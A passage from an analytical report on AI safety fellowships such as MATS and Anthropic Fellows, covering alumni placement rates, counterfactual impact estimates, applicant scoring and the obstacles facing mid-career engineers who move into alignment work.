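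In a smaller survey, MATS contacted the 36 fellows who stayed on for a four-month extension in 2024, and 18 replied about five months after the extension ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and three were unemployed. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. These fellows had passed a further selection to get the extension, so they were probably stronger than average. Companies have hired many more safety researchers since then, so recent fellows may well have had an easier time.

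MATS surveyed its alumni again in late 2025 and received 123 replies. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of unsigned analyses of the programme's records, reports the results and warns readers to treat them as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The survey table puts 94% of the most recent group of 18 people at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, which would put nearly everyone in both categories. Either the table contains an error or the categories are very loose, so the job figures can't be used to check the 80%.

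### What fellows think helped

The 2025 survey also asked what MATS had done for its alumni's careers.

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

Skills come first in this table, although the accompanying summary plays them down and describes connections and résumés as the dominant answers. That description is more defensible if the résumé, connections and reference answers are combined, since all three concern being noticed and trusted by employers. Together they received 75 mentions, though probably from fewer than 75 people, since the same person could presumably give several answers.

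The 2024 survey produced a similar ranking. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them in job applications, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned having something to show employers. Only 8% thought it hadn't helped.

These answers suggest that fellowships provide research practice as well as contacts and a reference. If the pattern in the Polish trials holds, an engineer with a long record in software would benefit most from the contacts and the reference, though one who has never done research may also need the practice. The MATS surveys don't show whether this is true, because neither separates experienced alumni from recent students.

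One alumnus who had been a machine learning engineer thought their engineering skills would probably have improved more in their old job, because the problems there were technically harder. MATS had moved them towards faster, higher-level research work. That trade-off might be good for the field, but it is a disadvantage for someone who later wants to return to industry.

### Other fellowships

The largest dataset covering several programmes is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. Clay reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. The fellowships cover AI governance and journalism as well as technical research. About 80% of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay treats this figure as a rough indication because the profiles were classified quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, without a formal definition of working in AI safety.

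The 80% is still useful because Clay didn't rely on survey responses. If most of the alumni who ignored MATS's survey had left the field, a search of LinkedIn profiles should have found more who had left. The search would miss some of them, though, since people who leave the field may not list an old fellowship. The true share for the early MATS cohorts is probably much closer to 78% than to 36%.

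Clay also found that 139 people (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship. Each programme can count the same person's job as a success, so adding up the programmes' placements would exaggerate how many people they had supplied. Only 12.4% had done a fellowship before the one in question, which suggests that most fellows were new to these programmes. The 12.4% figure is probably too low, because people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

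Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its four-month fellowship since early 2025. It says over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety. In an advertisement for a related fellowship in economics and policy, Anthropic says that between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer.

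These figures should be more reliable than most, because an employer knows whom it has hired. They leave out fellows who found safety jobs elsewhere, so the total placement rate must be higher than 35%. But the fellowship is also a four-month job trial. Without it, Anthropic might have hired some of the same fellows through its ordinary application process, and would probably have filled many of the other posts with different people.

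Smaller programmes report similar or higher rates. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80% of the programme's first cohort are in full-time AI safety roles. According to Thomas-Walters, LASR Labs claims 90% in its recruitment posts, and Talos claims 70% (58 of 83) in an appeal for donations. Neither had published a full report on its results.

None of these sources breaks down its results by career stage. MATS reported the highest degrees of its 2024 respondents, but not what people with each degree went on to do. Clay leaves the link between background and career path as a question for others. This is a serious gap because fellows are mostly young. Kidd gave the median age at MATS as 27.

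An overall rate of 80% could hide a much lower rate among mid-career fellows. If one fellow in ten is mid-career, and 50% of them end up in the field compared with 83.3% of the others, the overall rate is still 80% (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 83.3). It is equally possible that mid-career fellows do better than average.

### From a placement rate to an effect

If half of the early MATS alumni would have entered alignment anyway, a 78% placement rate means the fellowship raised that share by 28 percentage points. The table shows how much this estimate depends on two unknown numbers.

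| Share who would have entered anyway | Effect if 57% are in the field | Effect if 78% are | Effect if 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37 points | 58 points | 70 points |
| 50% | 7 points | 28 points | 40 points |
| 70% | −13 points | 8 points | 20 points |

The fellowship would have a negative effect overall if it drove more people away from AI safety than it brought in. That seems unlikely, but the fellowship can still drive individuals away. One respondent to the 2024 survey felt out of place in the AI safety community after MATS and became less involved.

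Thomas-Walters suspects that many fellows would have entered the field anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come to MATS without any stipend, and people that motivated might well have found another way in. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since someone might work unpaid for ten weeks because they saw no other way to get a mentor. The figure is also weak evidence about people with mortgages and children, who may be just as committed but unable to go without pay.

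Kidd, replying to the audit, argued that the best applicants would presumably take a full-time safety job if they could get one, since it pays better and carries more prestige than a fellowship. That is a good reason to think most of them couldn't get one at the time, but they might have got one a year later, after more study, independent research or a different fellowship. In the Polish mentoring trial, 46% of those who lost the lottery found technology jobs anyway. MATS chooses its fellows from a much larger pool of applicants, so it is plausible that about half of them would also have found alignment jobs without the fellowship, although these jobs are far scarcer than technology jobs.

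Asking fellows directly doesn't settle how much the fellowships caused. When MATS asked alumni about their publications, 78% (coincidentally the same as the share working in alignment) said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Someone who thinks there was a one in ten chance that they would never have written the paper without the programme could honestly answer "possibly", so the combined figure is consistent with either a large effect or a small one.

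BlueDot tried to make a more careful estimate for its 2022 part-time introductory alignment course. It offered places to 342 people, and staff judged from their applications that 18 (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, staff searched for every participant online and sent a survey. They counted 123 people who were then working on AI safety more or less full-time, which they reported as 37% (123 ÷ 342 is about 36%).

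The increase of 105 people comes from a before-and-after comparison, like the one that made the first Per Scholas trial look almost twice as effective as it was. ChatGPT came out between the two counts and drew many people to AI, whether or not they had taken a course. Of the 105, 85 had already written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot thinks the course helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

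Those 20 people are 6% of those offered a place. At £440 per student, the course cost about £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20. The 20 are a better guide to what the course caused, but not an exact one, because some of them might have discovered the field by themselves and some of the other 85 might have given up without help.

An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams, similarly estimated that 5 to 10% of participants plausibly became researchers who would otherwise not have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. Both estimates rest on judgements about individuals, and both concern programmes that are shorter and easier to enter than MATS. They show that a programme's estimated effect can be far below its placement rate, but not that the effect of MATS is 6 points.

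### Who would have had the job?

A fellow adds little to the field by taking a job that an equally good person would otherwise have taken, even if the fellow would never have found a safety job without the programme. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published anything on whether this happens. Thomas-Walters suggests asking managers who hire a fellow which other candidates were finalists and what they would have done without the fellow. 80,000 Hours has come closest to doing this, reporting 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

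Fellows who start organisations create jobs for others. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded a start-up in AI safety. In the 2024 survey, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. A founder of Timaeus, another research group, thought something like its research agenda would have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Founders may give too much credit to a programme that helped them, but they also know how their organisations began. If even a few of these accounts are right, the placement rate doesn't capture the programme's largest effects.

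### The value of arriving sooner

Kidd also objected that the audit measured the wrong thing, because MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, including people who would have entered the field anyway.

Getting people into the field sooner matters more over short periods. Suppose that, without the fellowship, 28 of 100 fellows would never have entered the field and another 50 would have entered a year later. Over ten years, the fellowship adds 280 years of work from the first group and 50 from the second. Over three years, it adds only 84 from the first group but still 50 from the second. A funder who expects AI to transform research within three years should therefore care a lot about speed, but a count of who is in the field after two years would miss this benefit.

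The only survey evidence on whether fellowships speed people up is about publications. In 2024, 10% of MATS alumni said the program had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. An evaluator could measure the effect on careers by recording when each person starts their first full-time safety job and comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

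### A lottery for places

A randomised trial would give the clearest answer. A programme could admit its outstanding applicants as usual, then fill the remaining places by lottery among applicants it considered about equally good. After 18 months, researchers would count how many of those admitted and rejected by lottery worked full-time on AI safety.

Kidd doubts that MATS could do this with acceptable tradeoffs. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and good mentors are scarcer than good fellows. A slightly weaker fellow would waste some of a mentor's time, which Kidd considers a serious loss when advanced AI may be only a few years away. The most valuable results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

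A lottery between two applicants picked by the same mentor, as in the Polish trial, would avoid the first difficulty. How much the quality of fellows fell would depend on how well mentors can judge which of two similar applicants is better, and the evidence suggests they can't do this very well. One senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later reviewed the ratings. The two who had done best had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average", according to Thomas-Walters.

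Some commenters worried that a lottery would be unfair to strong applicants who lost, and one suggested giving the losers a certificate to show that they had passed the selection. Since 30 alumni credited MATS with a stronger résumé, a certificate might give the losers part of that benefit. Any remaining gap between winners and losers would then come more from the research, the mentor and the contacts. To measure its full effect, a programme would have to withhold the certificate, or give it to only half of the losers and compare them with the rest.

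A small charity, Animal Advocacy Careers, has already run trials of this kind on career choice. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes one trial of a one-hour advice call, with 134 applicants, and another of a nine-week online course, with 321. In each, a random half of the applicants were offered the service and the rest were turned down. Six months later, those offered a call or a course had made more of the career changes the charity hoped for than those turned down.

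But more people in the control groups didn't answer the follow-up survey, so the remaining groups were no longer comparable. When another organisation reanalysed the data with different methods, none of the differences was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked everyone's jobs on LinkedIn, which doesn't depend on anyone replying. A fellowship trial should rely on that method from the start. The people classifying the jobs shouldn't know who won a place, and the programme should publish its definition of success before anyone sees the results.

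### Comparing people near the line

Thomas-Walters proposes an easier quasi-experiment that compares past applicants who scored just above a programme's cut-off with those who scored just below it. Other researchers have used this method to study early-career research grants. A programme would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data, but most of the work would be looking people up.

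This would not work everywhere. In summer 2026, MATS used a score to decide which applicants would reach the mentors, who then chose among them. The MATS analysis found that mentors almost never ranked the lowest-scoring applicants who reached them. Nearly everyone just above or below the cut-off therefore ended up without a place, so comparing the two groups would show nothing about the fellowship's effect. The informative comparison is at a later stage, between applicants who got an offer and those who were waitlisted.

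MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage* gives the numbers for that round: 126 offers and 63 people on the waitlist. Suppose that 80% of the first group and 60% of the second were working in AI safety 18 months later. The standard error of the 20-point gap, which measures how much it could vary by chance, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 126 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 63) ≈ 0.071, or about 7 points

The 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 to 34 points. A study of this size would detect a true difference of 20 points about four times out of five, but a difference of 10 points only about three times in ten. Researchers would need about four such cohorts to detect a 10-point difference as reliably as a 20-point one. MATS planned three programmes for 2026, so it could gather four cohorts in less than two years if later waitlists were of similar size.

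Comparing people who got offers with those on the waitlist also introduces selection bias, which a larger sample would not fix. Mentors gave offers to the applicants they ranked highest. If 65% of the people with offers would have entered the field without MATS, compared with 60% of those on the waitlist, then 5 of the 20 points would be selection bias. The bias should be smaller than the 24 points in the Polish mentoring trial, because mentors thought well enough of everyone on the waitlist to rank them, but it could still be as large as the effect of MATS.

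Other errors would make the estimated effect too small. Some people on the waitlist get a place later when others decline, and some go to a rival fellowship, so the comparison group receives much of the same help. Researchers would also have to count people who turned down an offer as part of the offered group. These people may have declined because they already had a better job, and dropping them would make MATS look worse than it is. Comparing only the last person each mentor accepted with the first one they didn't would reduce the selection bias, but with a much smaller sample.

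Comparing applicants near the admission cutoff also excludes the strongest ones. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, said that it mostly runs its courses for the best three of about 15 participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that these are also the people most likely to succeed without a course. That may be true of getting a job, but it is less obviously true of founding an organisation like Apollo. For a funder deciding whether to add places, borderline applicants are the right ones to study, since they would fill those places.

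Measuring the effect on experienced people would be harder still. If one in ten applicants in the 2026 comparison were mid-career, it would include about 13 with offers and 6 on the waitlist, and the standard error would be about 23 points. Bringing that back down to 7 points would take about ten cohorts of the same size. MATS alone, at three cohorts a year, would need more than three years, so it would be more practical for several programmes to pool their records. They would have to agree on what counts as a safety job and ask every applicant how many years they had worked. ML4Good has said it will aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort, and MATS is preparing a new analysis of its impact.

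## Who gets in, and what keeps experienced applicants out?

MATS offered places to 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for its summer 2026 fellowship, or 5.7%. At that rate, any programme will turn away some people who would have done well. This may happen more often to career changers, because most of their achievements are in another field and reviewers may not know how to judge those achievements.

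### The summer 2026 round

Like the 2025 alumni survey, these figures come from the 31 unsigned analyses of MATS records dated 10 May 2026. The analyses read like an internal planning document for the autumn round. Their technical notes refer to an instruction file for Claude, so an AI agent probably did at least some of the work. They are detailed but not always consistent. For example, the number of empirical research applicants in the final stage is 638 in one analysis and 791 in another.

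A language model first screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications against written criteria, and MATS used the scores to decide who reached the final stage. The finalists applied to particular mentors, who tested or interviewed many of them and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS counted how many people got through each step:

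| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | – |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 40% |
| Tested, interviewed or ranked by a mentor | 519 | 65% |
| Ranked by a mentor | 189 | 36% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 67% |

The scoring stage removed 1,187 people, more than any other step, before mentors reviewed applications. Applicants for empirical research did slightly better than average, with 107 offers for 1,683 people (6.4%). These counts include both students and mid-career applicants, so an experienced engineer's odds could be higher or lower. Other programmes may be harder to enter. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring needs, puts the acceptance rate at many technical fellowships below 3%.

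### How the score treats a career changer

For empirical research, MATS combined its marks as follows:

score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

technical skill = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Research therefore counts for half of the total and software engineering for 10.5% (0.35 × 0.30). MATS also adjusted the research mark according to how relevant the applicant's experience was to their chosen mentors. It kept the full mark for directly relevant experience, and multiplied the mark by 0.85 for adjacent experience and by 0.60 for distant experience.

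Three hypothetical applicants differ only in research. Each gets 4 out of 4 for software engineering, 2 for machine learning, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills.

| Applicant | Research mark | After the discount | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good research in a directly relevant area | 3 | 3.0 | 2.86 |
| Equally good research in a distant field | 3 | 1.8 | 2.26 |
| Software engineer with little research, in a distant field | 1 | 0.6 | 1.66 |

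First-time applicants who reached the final stage for empirical research scored 2.44 on average. The first applicant is well above that and the second is below it, only because they did their research in different places. The discount lowers the software engineer's score by just 0.2 points, since the engineer had little research to discount. The engineer's problem is the weight given to research itself, because even a perfect mark for software engineering adds only 0.42 points compared with a zero.

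MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* reports that changing the discounts hardly affected how well the score predicted which finalists mentors would rank, and concludes that the discounts are close to optimal. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the analysis only tried multipliers from 0.4 to 0.7 for distant experience and never tested removing that discount. It also treated mentors' choices as the right answer. If mentors underrate people from distant fields, a score that also underrates them will predict the mentors' choices well.

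The same analysis is more encouraging for engineers who are new to machine learning. Once the other marks were accounted for, the machine learning mark, the largest part of the technical score, did not help predict whom mentors ranked, while the mathematics and software engineering marks both did. This is tentative, because mentors had ranked only 65 people in that sample. But it fits the call for a later round, in which MATS welcomed technical researchers without machine learning experience if they could show strong reasoning and research potential.

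Mentors also look for different skills. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors in control and oversight, which aim to stop a model doing harm even if it tries to, favoured software engineering and soft skills. Interpretability mentors favoured research and mathematics. Engineers who would suit a control project still had to do well enough on the common score first. MATS made an exception for 14 people because of their coding-test results. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 regular finalists with the lowest scores. These numbers are small, but the score may well have excluded other programmers whom mentors would have wanted.

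References followed a similar pattern. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of those who didn't. They ranked 4.4% of applicants who had a referee from an industry outside AI, compared with 9.2% of those who didn't. The referees themselves may not explain the difference, because people who already know someone in the field also tend to have more relevant experience.

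In the previous cohort, referee type was a weak predictor of fellows' later performance. Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10 in their mentors' ratings, and the rest averaged 7.31. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that referee type didn't improve predictions once reviewers' scores were taken into account. An engineer whose only referees are former managers may therefore be less likely to get in, despite being likely to perform about as well as other applicants.

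Not knowing which risks the field considers most important looks like an easier barrier to overcome. MATS asked applicants to put AI risks in order of importance and compared their answers with a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth that agreed most with the reference order, and 3.8% in the fifth that agreed least. The number of AI safety activities an applicant had done barely mattered. An outsider can learn what the field worries about in a few days of reading, though applicants also do better on the question if they share the field's opinions.

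### What applications predict

After a fellowship, mentors rate each fellow's skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares these ratings with the fellows' applications in three earlier cohorts. The application measures included education and coding scores and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' marks for things such as publications and independence in research.

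R², the share of the variation in ratings that the application measures account for, was 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26 in the three cohorts. The analysis's figure of less than 25% is wrong for two of them, but the measures' real predictive power is probably lower than these R² values. Each comparison included only 55 to 67 fellows, and in a group that small even meaningless measures will appear to explain some of the variation. Five random numbers per person would account for about 9% of the variation among 57 people (5 ÷ 56), so the 0.08 may be pure noise.

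Some of the remaining variation comes from things no application could reveal, such as whether a mentor and fellow get on or whether the project works. The ratings are also rough, because mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. MATS concludes that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

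MATS reports that reviewers' marks for publications were the most consistent predictor across cohorts. That is unfortunate for engineers, few of whom have published research. But an unpublished engineer won't necessarily do badly. The analysis doesn't separate engineers whose employers never wanted papers from students who spent three years in a university laboratory and published nothing, though their positions are different.

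MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines the timed coding test in the same three cohorts. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78% of the time. Among the people who became fellows, however, coding scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02).

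This doesn't prove that the test is useless, because of a statistical problem called range restriction. When a programme selects people partly on a test, the people it admits have similar scores, and similar scores can't explain much of the difference in how they perform. Suppose that coding scores have a correlation of 0.40 with performance among all applicants, and that they vary half as much among fellows as among applicants. The correlation among fellows would be:

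0.40 × 0.5 ÷ √(1 − 0.40² + 0.40² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.21

A correlation of 0.21 would usually be indistinguishable from zero in a cohort of 70. But the three cohorts together have 198 fellows, and their average correlation is about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.05. That interval excludes 0.21, so range restriction of this size can't account for the whole result. Either the restriction was more severe, or coding scores are less related to research performance than 0.40 implies, or something else lowered the correlation.

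One possible explanation is that selectors accept a weak coding score only from someone who is outstanding in another way. Among the people they admit, those with low coding scores would then tend to have other strengths, and good coders would look worse by comparison. As this explanation predicts, mentors in all three cohorts gave fellows with higher coding scores lower marks for commitment to the mission.

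The same caution applies to MATS's overall score. Among all applicants for empirical research, an applicant whom a mentor ranked outscored one whom no mentor ranked 82% of the time. Among finalists, this fell to 68%. Part of the fall is automatic, since mentors could hardly rank people who never reached them. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the score and results on a five-hour research engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI jointly gave to some finalists. But only 87 people completed the test, and all had already passed several rounds of selection.

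MATS is not unusual in finding selection hard. Sackett (2021) re-examined decades of hiring research, much of which had tried to correct for range restriction, and concluded that most methods predict job performance considerably less well than estimated in earlier reviews. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, predicted performance best.

If luck plays a large part in which strong applicants get in, it makes sense for them to apply again. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some had probably improved in the meantime. Others may have come close the first time, while people with no real chance gave up. Applying again is easy for a student, but an engineer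 who has arranged a leave of absence around one start date may have to wait another year.

### Applying for jobs from outside

An experienced person may prefer to skip the fellowship and apply for a job. In a 2026 study, researchers interviewed 18 professionals who were trying to move into AI safety, averaging about 15 years of experience, and seven people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. Most of the 18 came forward after the team published an article on problems in the field's hiring, and people who had found the move easy would have had less reason to respond. Many of the 18 also wanted work in areas such as operations, policy or communications. Their experience is therefore only a rough guide to what an engineer would face when applying for research jobs.

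One of them went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then learned that the final interviewer hadn't read what they had submitted. Seven had come to feel they couldn't keep trying. The study doesn't separate people who had already found work from those still looking, so it gives no success rate.

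Employers were struggling too. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Recruiters spend an estimated 30 seconds to about five minutes on each application, so a first reading of all 670 would take roughly six to 56 hours. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who looked ready for the next stage. With one vacancy, at least 19 of them would be rejected even if the manager chose perfectly.

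A recruiter with 30 seconds to read an application will look for something familiar. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that mostly measured how well the applicants knew the AI safety community: which events they had been to, which programmes they had done and whether they used the right vocabulary. Three organisations found it hard to judge credentials from outside that community, and nine candidates didn't know what evidence employers wanted. One candidate with ten years in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what to build.

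A long career in another field is hard to interpret, so employers who can't spare anyone to supervise a new hire have good reason to be cautious. Some candidates with impressive records in operations did badly in work trials, while another whose background looked less suitable did very well. This problem may be less serious for research engineers, because an employer can set them a programming task and look at the result. But a programming task won't reveal much about research taste, so employers may still rely on referees they know to judge that.

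Successif, an organisation that advises mid-career and senior professionals, recommends getting to know people in the field. In more than 400 sessions with over 200 professionals, it has seen advisees spend too much time on courses because studying feels safer than applying. One advisee talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable job. Even at an hour each, those conversations would take only two and a half weeks of full-time work, half the length of the ARENA course. Successif's examples are success stories, so they don't show how many people had 100 conversations without finding a job. But the Polish mentoring trial also suggests that contacts help experienced people most.

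### Pay, place and family

The engineer in the earlier example earned $200,000 a year, or about $3,850 a week. The cost of a fellowship in lost income varies widely by programme. MATS paid $15,000 for summer 2026 and also covered housing, meals and travel. It paid $5,000 a month for its shorter autumn programme. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, about the same as the engineer's salary.

| Fellowship | Length | Total stipend | Pay given up, less stipend |
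|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $31,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | About $11,500 | $27,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | About $67,000 | None |

An engineer who can take unpaid leave risks no more than the amount in the last column. One who has to resign could lose another $100,000 in pay if it then took six months to find a job, and no stipend covers that loss.

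Location can also keep applicants out. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says the winter 2027 programme requires 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, in person in Berkeley or London, although remote or part-time participation is sometimes possible. According to the listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, most fellows that summer were due to work in Berkeley, with London as a fallback for anyone who couldn't get an American visa. Anthropic's security fellows can work remotely from the United States, Britain or Canada, but they must already have the right to work in one of them. The listing *AI Security Fellow* says Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for the programme.

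Many 24-year-olds would happily spend twelve weeks in Berkeley, but a parent with a working partner and children at school might have to spend that time away from them. There is no guarantee of a job afterwards, and a good chance that any job would require moving permanently. Weekend courses like TARA's let such people learn the tools at home, but the next step is usually full-time research in one of a few cities.

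*On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety*, by someone who entered the field after 15 years of editorial work in Russian-language media, argues that these obstacles have to be tackled together. A grant is little use to someone who can't get a visa, and a conference livestream leaves out the conversations that lead to jobs. The essay distinguishes obstacles that people can reduce through their own effort from those they can't. Someone with unfamiliar credentials can publish a small, reproducible evaluation and let employers judge it. But effort alone can't produce savings, and making contacts while living on another continent is slow. This is one person's experience, but a software engineer in Warsaw or Nairobi would recognise most of it.

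### Grants for changing career

Some funders will pay people to make the move. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* program offers between $20,000 and $200,000 and has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. The average grant would replace roughly four months of the engineer's salary or cover a year of more modest living. The application takes about 45 minutes, and BlueDot aims to decide in about two weeks, compared with eight months for the hiring process.

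The conditions are harder to meet in mid-career. BlueDot wants evidence that applicants are already moving towards AI safety or biosecurity, such as recent research or technical work, so someone with a demanding job has to produce it on evenings and weekends. During the grant, they can't keep even a part-time job. BlueDot also can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China, which together have a large share of the world's engineers.

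*Career development and transition funding*, from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, is open to people in any country and at any career stage. The funder would consider, for example, a former senior machine learning engineer who wants six months to study and explore options, or a professor taking a year's sabbatical. It may turn down good applicants who can get equivalent funding elsewhere. BlueDot is more flexible about this and will fund people who could have made the move without its money, if the money would get them there sooner or let them attempt something more ambitious.

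Alexandra Souly, a past Coefficient Giving grant recipient who worked on cloud automation as a software engineer at Microsoft, is close to the kind of engineer this retraining is meant to reach. After a BlueDot course, Souly used a grant to leave Microsoft and take a master's degree in machine learning. Souly then did an internship at a research centre in Berkeley before joining the UK's AI Security Institute, so the move took more than a course. Another recipient, Bryce Cai, estimated that a career move would have happened several months later without the money. The funder chose these examples, so they show that such moves are possible but not that they are typical.

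### A weekend workshop as a way in

A grant is only useful to someone who already wants to change career. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that the field instead seek out people with strong records in their own professions and invite them to a short workshop. Those who wanted to switch would get a transition grant, then help finding a job or a co-founder. The plan is modelled on Praxis, an event that invited champion debaters to two days of talks on AI safety, with some reading beforehand and help with applications afterwards for those who were interested.

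The post claims that experienced professionals mainly lack knowledge of AI safety, and that a week of reading and a weekend workshop could teach them enough. One commenter was "pretty skeptical", but thought this might be enough for someone in operations, who could learn the rest over time. Another point in the comments was that people can learn facts about a field quickly, but need help to understand how people in it think.

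The claim is too optimistic for technical research, since ARENA needs five weeks just to teach the tools. The post is mainly about managers, communications staff and people who run organisations, though it also raises the question of whether the method would work for mathematicians and physicists. A weekend might be enough to interest a physicist in alignment, but it would not be enough to train them as an alignment researcher.

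The post's case for headhunting is stronger. Many people who apply to MATS might enter the field without help, whereas a physicist who had never considered it probably wouldn't, so a workshop could deserve more of the credit for each person it brought in. But most of those invited will have jobs they enjoy and, like the uninjured Danish workers, may not want to retrain. The post also overstates how reliably a good record predicts a good recruit. Applications are poor predictors of mentors' ratings, and some of those operations candidates did poorly in work trials.

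Commenters also objected to making the move too easy, because people who have to study at night and give up some income to get in are likely to care about the work. One commenter thought such filters were underrated, but admitted that family commitments can stop even dedicated people. Both observations seem right. But hardship tests savings, childcare and visa status as well as commitment, and a selector can't tell which of these stopped a particular applicant.

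A short paid project would be a better test. The essay on non-Anglophone entrants recommends this kind of work, with a defined task and a result that others can inspect. For about $17,000, an organisation could pay the engineer from the earlier example their usual salary for a month to build and check one evaluation remotely. The organisation would see how the engineer handles a doubtful result, which it can't learn from a coding test or résumé, and the engineer would find out whether they like the work before leaving their current career.

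## What limits how many newcomers the field can absorb?

A field's absorptive capacity is the number of newcomers it can supervise, employ and make productive in a given time. The scarcest resource sets the limit. If alignment organisations have mentors for 300 newcomers next year, money to pay 200 and vacant posts for 150, they can take 150. Creating another 100 posts would raise that to 200, the most they have money to pay. If a donor then doubled the budget, they could take 250, one for each post. A better training course would not change any of these limits, though it might change who gets the places.

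### Why employers want people who need little supervision

Employers in the field often say they lack senior people who can supervise others. This was a major theme of the 23 interviews that John Teichman of MATS conducted in late 2025 with people at AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and funders. The interviewees were typically founders, hiring managers, or leaders of a team or programme.

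According to MATS, a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before mentoring quality falls, and an organisation that grows too quickly overwhelms its existing staff. More money doesn't solve this. Employers respond by hiring people who need almost no supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute straight away.

A shortage of supervision also makes a hiring mistake more harmful. Suppose a supervisor has six hours a week for three juniors. If one of them turns out to need four hours, the other two get one hour each. Employers therefore want strong evidence before they hire. They most trust their own experience of working with the candidate, followed by a firm endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they know. They give both more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. They give little weight to ordinary academic references,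 because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Career changers often lack a referee whom these employers know, and a fellowship can give them one. But some interviewees found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted a four-week trial purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. They also suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence.

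The interviews are summarised as impressions, without a count of how many people held each view. MATS also chose the organisations, and because it runs a fellowship, it benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are an important route to a job. But the career changers and employers in *New talent is coming to AI safety* described similar caution. Posts stayed open for months despite hundreds of applications, and some organisations said they preferred an empty post to the wrong hire. Seven of the career changers found this understandable but doubted that it still served the field, since the same community takes large risks when it makes grants.

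Job advertisements also lean towards senior people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles open at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. It classes 46% as explicitly senior, based on titles such as director or chief of staff, and only 6% (about four roles) as open to people early in their careers. Only 11 roles stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. The sample is small and includes posts outside research. A mid-career engineer would easily meet a four-year minimum if the employer counted years in another field.

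Some employers are less strict than this suggests. 80,000 Hours' newsletter *Survey results* (2025), which drew on a survey of hiring managers, concluded that people don't need ten years' experience to contribute and often just need initiative and a willingness to learn.

### Are mentors scarce?

Plenty of researchers are willing to mentor. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS received applications from 87 would-be mentors, who together wanted 223 fellows, but it expected to admit 80 fellows.

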